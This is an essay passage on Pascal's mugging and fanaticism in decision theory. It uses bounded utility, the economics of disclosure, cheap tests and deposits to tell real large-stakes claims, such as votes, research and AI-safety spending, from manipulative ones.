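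One could avoid this by adopting what Russell calls separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better, but Russell shows that this principle is too strong. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and we toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each outcome has one life fewer. W is clearly better than either, so by separability, two copies of W in different galaxies are better than X in one and Y in the other.

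Suppose an extra coin flip now links the outcomes of X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. Each gamble on its own has the same probabilities as before, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. So X and Y together are no worse than the two copies of W, and separability contradicts stochastic dominance. A version of separability limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids this contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe that version but not the general principle.

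The philosopher Wilkinson argues for fanaticism from our uncertainty about the past. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than some safe option. But Tarsney's result implies that wide enough uncertainty about lives the choice doesn't affect can make the long shot dominate. Wilkinson imagines an agent whose uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and who must therefore prefer the long shot. If she knew the facts about the Indus Valley, they surely shouldn't affect her decision, so she would find the long shot no better. She knows this would happen whatever the facts turned out to be. It seems absurd to hold a preference that she is sure to lose when she learns more, and Wilkinson finds it less absurd to accept fanaticism.

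Russell shows that fanaticism leads to the same absurdity. A fanatic can construct a lottery that is better than every one of its possible outcomes, as W is for someone who maximises expected lives. If she can choose between that lottery and an independent one with slightly better outcomes, the second stochastically dominates the first. But once she learns the second lottery's result, she has only a finite number of lives, which is worse than the lottery she turned down. She knows in advance that she will wish she had chosen differently. So the principle that Wilkinson relies on, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

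A claimant can also exploit this regret. A fanatic would give up any prize she wins for a new ticket, so the claimant can keep selling her tickets and taking back the prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that she would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite good, which exposes her to Pascal's original wager.

A bounded utility function avoids the regret, but Russell finds that it has odd consequences. If near and distant lives count towards one ceiling, even known facts about distant galaxies can change what an agent should do at home. If each region has its own ceiling, those facts no longer matter, but a region can become so good that no further improvement there makes up for a large loss elsewhere. Weaker principles that apply only to finitely many possibilities still favour fanaticism, about either good outcomes or bad ones. Russell declines to choose between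 the consistent views and calls all of them strange.

### Doubts about the ceiling

An agent who chooses a ceiling can hardly be certain it is correct. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles this doubt by maximising expected utility across theories, any credence at all in a fanatical theory makes her fanatical.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that utility has a ceiling of 10^9 happy days and gives 1% to the view that it has none, with a day worth the same on both views. Her credence that Pascal's mugger will deliver the N happy days he promises is 10^−16. The unbounded view then contributes 0.01 × 10^−16 × N to her sum, which equals the value of one day when N is 10^18. That is only 100 times the offer he would need if she were certain there was no ceiling. Bostrom's mugger offered 10^18 days, and he can easily offer more.

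She could instead value each option at its median across theories. The theory with 99% of her credence would then determine her choice, and she would keep her wallet. But a median also ignores large stakes that are quite likely to be real. She would take an option that is slightly better under a theory with 51% of her credence, even if it is catastrophic under a theory with the other 49%.

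## What should an agent do with a large claim it cannot verify?

An agent who meets a claimant has to decide before philosophers agree about ceilings and fanaticism. But she can often learn more about the claim, or change the terms of the deal, before her choice of decision rule matters.

The agent can first estimate how much more likely the claimant would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. This ratio depends on what the claimant gains by making it. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that her brakes are unsafe, and a mechanic who would do the repair tells her that they are. If he always says this when brakes are unsafe, and half the time when they are safe, the ratio is 2 and her credence rises to 18%. A friend who earns nothing from the repair might also always say it when brakes are unsafe, but only 2% of the time when they are safe. The ratio would then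 be 50, and his warning would raise her credence from 10% to 85%.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a message neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and good news if it becomes more likely as the true value rises. A mugger's promise is cheap talk, so it is close to neutral. A bigger promise is no better evidence unless honest people and liars tend to promise different amounts.

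### Threats, offers and warnings

Yudkowsky's stranger threatened to kill people, while Bostrom's mugger offered a reward. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that this difference is crucial, and that the problem disappears in the threat version if the agent commits in advance to ignoring blackmail.

A threat is worth making only if the victim might give in. If making one takes a dollar's worth of effort and the demand is five dollars, a robber gains only by threatening people who are more than 20% likely to pay. He has no reason to threaten someone he knows has committed never to pay, so she keeps her money and nobody gets hurt. But if he doesn't know about her commitment or doesn't believe it, he will threaten her anyway.

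"Disappears" is still too strong. Suppose a stranger can kill N people. If he knows the agent will pay, he threatens her, and there is some chance e that he kills them even after taking the money. If he knows she will refuse, there is some chance d that he threatens her anyway and carries it out. The expected deaths are e × N if she pays and d × N if she refuses, and the five dollars is negligible by comparison. She should therefore commit to refusing if d is smaller than e.

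N multiplies both sides, so the stranger can't change which policy is better by stating a larger number. There is some reason to expect d to be the smaller, since a person who pays invites the stranger to come back, and each visit is another chance for something to go wrong. But d might be larger if the stranger is cruel or has never heard of her policy, and paying would then be better by an astronomical margin.

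A commitment to refuse all offers has a drawback that a commitment to refuse threats lacks. It keeps liars away, but honest people will also take their offers elsewhere, and the agent loses what they would have given her. On Pascal's own figures, a plan to refuse the mugger's deal would leave him 99 utils worse off.

A claimant can also turn a threat into an offer by changing a few words. "Pay me or I will kill them" becomes "They are about to die, and I will save them if you pay me." The two differ only in whether the victims were in danger before he arrived, which the agent can't check. If he knows that she ignores threats, he will make the offer instead.

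Balfour's mugger in the pub gives Pascal a warning rather than a threat or an offer. He says that a secret organisation he has nothing to do with is making the plague. No commitment by Pascal could deter the organisation, because it doesn't want anything from him. A policy of ignoring warnings would also be dangerous, since it would mean ignoring fire alarms.

### When silence counts against a claim

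An agent who can't dismiss every offer and warning has to tell the good ones from the bad, and she can sometimes learn from what the claimant leaves out.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside. He can stay silent or be vague, but he can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples later and hold him to a guarantee. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

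Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who may withhold data but can't falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds would hurt his case, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman therefore discloses everything relevant. In another version, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he showed. A donor who sees a charity's best three studies out of twenty should likewise assume that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three.

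The mugger had an easy way to prove his powers. An Operator who can add 1,000 quadrillion days to a life could presumably put ten livres in Pascal's other pocket. Suppose that only one genuine Operator in 1,000 would ask for a wallet without first giving a demonstration like this. The lack of a demonstration then cuts Pascal's credence from one in 10 quadrillion to about one in 10 quintillion. The promise now has an expected value of only a tenth of a util, so he should keep his wallet.

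The mugger can reply by promising 1,000 times as much. Grossman's seller can't do this, because every seller with any apples discloses them, so a seller who stays silent must have an empty box. The mugger's failure to demonstrate his powers would be equally conclusive only if Pascal were certain that laziness, secrecy or a prohibition never stops a genuine Operator from demonstrating them.

An agent can infer more from a claimant's silence when the claimant says he cares about the outcome himself. Pascal asks Balfour's mugger why he doesn't buy the pint, and the man says he left his wallet at home. Someone who really thought the human future depended on £2 would have borrowed it from the barman.

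An honest claimant may also have good reasons to offer no proof, such as the cost of providing it. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost of disclosure prevents full disclosure only if it is large enough to offset the benefit. A mugger gains only the price he asks, however much he promises, so an honest one who wants ten livres won't spend fifty proving his claim. Offering no proof would be more suspicious if he asked for a million.

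Another reason is that he may have no evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists uncertainty about whether a person has evidence, alongside cost, as a reason full disclosure fails. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports a common finding that full disclosure fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence a person has and he can't prove that he has none.

Suppose that a charity's true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that half of all charities have an evaluation that reveals it. If a charity publishes nothing, donors can't tell whether it has been evaluated. In equilibrium, evaluated charities publish results above about 41 and hide the rest. The charities that publish nothing are then all the unevaluated ones, worth 50 on average, and the evaluated ones with results below that threshold, worth about 21 on average. Together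 they average about 41, so donors are right to value a charity that publishes nothing at less than 50 but well above 0.

### When even an honest claimant can't prove it

If no seller can prove anything, buyers learn nothing from a seller's silence either, and good and bad sellers get the same price. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. *Markets for Rhetorical Services*, an economics paper about persuasion, describes how it affected patent medicines in the United States. Pamphlets full of lies at first increased demand for tonics such as Dr. Shoop's Restorative. Customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever it was selling. They became so sceptical that the advertising market essentially collapsed, which would have hurt even a firm with a good tonic.

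Grossman describes how sellers can use guarantees when quality is hard to prove but results are easy to see. A lawyer may be unable to show a client how good he is, but he can charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. A manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns. A buyer with a complete guarantee doesn't need to know the quality, and she can infer that a seller who offers less is probably hiding something.

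Pascal could suggest similar terms, such as leaving the ten livres with an innkeeper who will hand them over on Pascal's two-hundredth birthday. A real Operator of the Seventh Dimension could surely wait that long, but a robber would have no reason to accept. If the man insists on having the money tonight, that is some evidence that he can't deliver.

This works only if someone can see the result. Nobody in our world could count the deaths in a simulation run outside it. If the brewery's vaccine stopped the plague, a drinker would see the same thing as if there had never been a plague. A dishonest claimant will therefore prefer a story that nobody can check even afterwards. An agent should be suspicious if the claimant could have made a similar claim that she could check. But some honest warnings are about events that nobody can observe in time, and then she has only her prior and whatever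 evidence she can gather herself.

### A cheap test

Evidence can be useful even when it falls short of proof. Suppose a claimant promises an agent 1,000,000 units for 100, and her credence that he will deliver is 1 in 100,000. The promise has an expected value of 10 units, so she should refuse. But she can pay 5 units to run a test that every honest claimant passes and that 1% of dishonest claimants pass by luck or trickery.

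About 1% of all claimants pass the test. A pass raises her credence roughly a hundredfold, to 0.001, so the promise is then worth about 999 units and paying about 899. Since he has about a 1 in 100 chance of passing, the plan to test him and pay only if he passes is worth about 9 units before the cost of the test and about 4 after it.

In general, let f be the chance that a dishonest claimant passes and k the cost of the test. When p is small, the plan is worth roughly

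p × N − c × f − k.

The claimant's number appears in this formula too, so he can influence how much she spends on checking him:

| Stated payoff | Price | What she would do without a test | Most she would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | Refuse | 9 |
| 5 million | 100 | Refuse | 49 |
| 10 million | 100 | Indifferent | 99 |
| 100 million | 100 | Pay | 99 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | Refuse | 8,999 |

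At a price of 100, the test is never worth more than about 99 units to her. Once the stated payoff passes 10 million, she would pay without a test, so the test can only save her the price when he fails. But the claimant also sets the price. In the last row he raises it along with the payoff, and she becomes willing to spend nearly 9,000 units to investigate a man she still believes is lying. If a friend of his runs the laboratory, he could benefit from what she spends on the test even if he fails it.

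She therefore needs a limit on testing that doesn't depend on N. She could set aside a fixed sum each year for checking strangers' claims, and spend it on cheap tests that separate honest people from liars well. Or she could require each claimant to leave a deposit, say 5 units, which she returns if he passes. A liar has a 1% chance of winning 100 units and a 99% chance of losing 5, so he loses about 4 units on average and does better to stay away. An honest claimant gets his deposit back. The deposit won't deter people who sincerely believe a false claim, though, because they expect to pass.

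The test also has to stay difficult to cheat. If liars practise until 10% of them pass, a pass raises her credence only to about 1 in 10,000. The promise is then worth about 100 units, the same as the price, so the test is useless. Repeating it may not help, because a trick that works once will probably work again. The test must also measure the right thing. A man who delivers ten units as promised has shown only that he can deliver ten units, and a swindler hoping for a larger payment might do the same.

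### Refusing stakes that are real

An agent could avoid every mugging by refusing whenever the payoff is huge and the chance is small, but she would also refuse some very good options. *Humanizing Expected Value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a disease that will kill 5 million people within ten years. Someone could become a doctor and save 500 of them, or become a researcher with a 0.1% chance of finding a cure for everyone. Many people would choose to be the doctor, because the researcher will almost certainly save nobody. But each patient has a 0.01% chance of being saved by the doctor and a 0.1% chance of being saved by the researcher, so any patient who didn't know whom the doctor would treat would prefer the research.

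A commenter asked where this reasoning stops, since a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 5 trillion people has the same expected value. Another suggested stopping at the point where the main question becomes whether the numbers are right.

That seems a better answer than any fixed probability, and taking the patient's point of view doesn't give us such a probability. With 5 trillion patients, each would still be ten times more likely to survive if the author chose research. But the argument depends on the patients existing. In the post, 5 million people have the disease whatever the author decides. In the alley, the only evidence that there are any victims is the stranger's word, and the agent can't take the point of view of people who probably don't exist.

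A small probability, such as the chance of a house fire that people insure against, isn't suspicious in itself. "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" argues that risks of about one in a million shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging, since people routinely take precautions against them. Yudkowsky has long complained that people call an argument Pascalian whenever the stakes are large, and in one online discussion he insisted that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's wager.

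Yudkowsky also distinguishes the chance that a whole effort succeeds from the chance that one contribution makes the difference. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster. A donor who gives $1,000 adds, on average, only 1 in 10 million to the chance of success. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this a case of Pascal's wager, because each contributor to any large effort that either succeeds or fails has a similarly small chance of making the difference.

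Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, answers a careless version of this defence. Some people say that work on AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger says he can make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because what matters is the chance that your payment changes the result. Thornley thinks that work on AI safety has a high enough chance of changing the result that it isn't a Pascal's mugging.

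Thornley is right about the calculation, which has from the start used the difference that paying makes. But Yudkowsky's distinction still helps tell the cases apart. If a million people each give $1,000 to the project, together they buy a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, whereas a million people giving the stranger their wallets wouldn't make him any more likely to control God's coin.

### Telling real stakes from manipulation

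Voting is a useful comparison because it also offers a tiny probability of a large payoff, but involves no mugger. Suppose a voter in a close election has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and the better candidate would benefit each of 10 million people by £100. Her vote is then worth £100 in expectation to those people combined. She can check her estimate of the probability against the size of the electorate and the margins in past elections. Even if the better candidate would benefit each person by only £20, her vote is still worth £20, which may well justify half an hour of her time.

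Now suppose a canvasser tells her that the other candidate will somehow destroy a quadrillion future lives. If she votes only because of that number, she has fallen for a Pascal's mugging, even though her chance of deciding the election is the same as before. The two cases differ in who chose the number, whether there is evidence for it besides his claim, and whether she would still vote if the number were much lower.

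She should ask these questions about every number that matters, because a claimant can mix good numbers with bad ones. Pascal buys the pint only because Balfour's mugger combines an unsupported story about a brewery with researchers' estimates of the human future. If Pascal kept his guess of one in a quadrillion for the story but counted only the 8 billion or so people alive today, his £2 would save 0.000008 lives in expectation, at a cost of £250,000 per life. He could do much more good by giving the money to an ordinary health charity.

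Independent evidence also has to support the part of the claim that is in doubt. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* contrasts the mugger with companies that freeze the dead for later revival. Such a company can point to customers who trust it, some scientific groundwork and at least one life insurer that deals with it, which is much more than the mugger has. But a life insurer pays out when a customer dies, whether or not anyone revives him, so its involvement shows only that the business is serious, not that revival will work.

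A claimant may also supply the probability instead of the payoff. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to this in arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who says that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. The post replies that 1% is a strong claim and needs evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as everybody having to listen to Christmas carols forever, and the post's author would give that one a probability below 10^−100.

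The post is particularly critical of the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon become very low. The versions that imply the greatest value require a risk of perhaps 10–20% this century, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and no return to higher levels for a million years or longer. The post also warns that using the argument repeatedly makes the combined probability very small. If a case depends on a dozen independent claims and each is given a probability of 1%, the whole case has a probability of 10^−24.

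Chappell answers that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that neither side may treat its own priors as the default. This is fair, but it means both sides need to argue for their figures, and it doesn't justify the 1%. The warning about repetition is also weaker than it seems, unless something limits N. A probability of 10^−24 reduces ten quadrillion future lives to almost nothing in expectation, but another writer quoted in the post uses 10^52 future lives, which would still leave an expected 10^28.

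Changing one input at a time shows which one such a dispute depends on. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, also quoted in the post, suggest it is plausible that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, that comes to an expected 100 lives per dollar. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and we count only the 8 billion people alive today, it comes to one life for every $12,500, which is cheap by the standards of public safety spending in rich countries. The case for the spending therefore doesn't depend on the ten quadrillion figure. It is much more sensitive to the probability. At 1 in 10 million, the cost per present life rises to $1.25 million, so a sceptic should question the probability first.

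The second half of Balfour's dialogue is harder, because there is no claimant left to distrust. The mugger tells Pascal that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him from now on. He says that when Pascal chooses between two grocers, he should consider that one route passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop on this route has calming blue packaging, while its rival's is a fierce orange, so if he supports the blue shop, some future leader may shop there and be less likely to act rashly. The mugger admires the story but replies, much as Yudkowsky did about rewards for refusing, that the two risks are very unlikely to match exactly.

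Even after allowing for a 99% chance that humanity will die out later anyway, Pascal values the future at 100 trillion lives, or 2 × 10^18 days. A difference of 1 in 2 × 10^18 between the two shops' risks therefore outweighs a day of his own convenience. He can't estimate the risks that precisely, and the next story he thinks of could reverse his choice.

| Case | Who supplied the decisive numbers? | Evidence apart from the claim | Does the choice survive a lower figure? |
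|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's alley | The mugger, and Pascal's guess | None | No, it fails if the promise is 1,000 times smaller |
| Balfour's pint | Researchers, the mugger and Pascal's guess | Only for the size of the future | No, it fails if only people alive today count |
| The two grocers | Researchers and Pascal's imagination | None about which shop is safer | No, a new story can reverse it |
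| A close election | Public records and the voter | Electoral rolls and past margins | Yes, at a fifth of the benefit |
| The medical researcher | The person choosing the career | The number of patients, and perhaps the record of similar research | Yes, unless the chance of a cure is less than a tenth as high |

A strict expected-value maximiser can't treat a bad row in this table as a sufficient reason to refuse. Many sound decisions depend on a single number, and an honest scientist with a new discovery may at first have only her own word for it. The answers help the agent decide what to check when she can't check everything. In the pub, Pascal could telephone the brewery instead of checking the estimates of the Earth's future.
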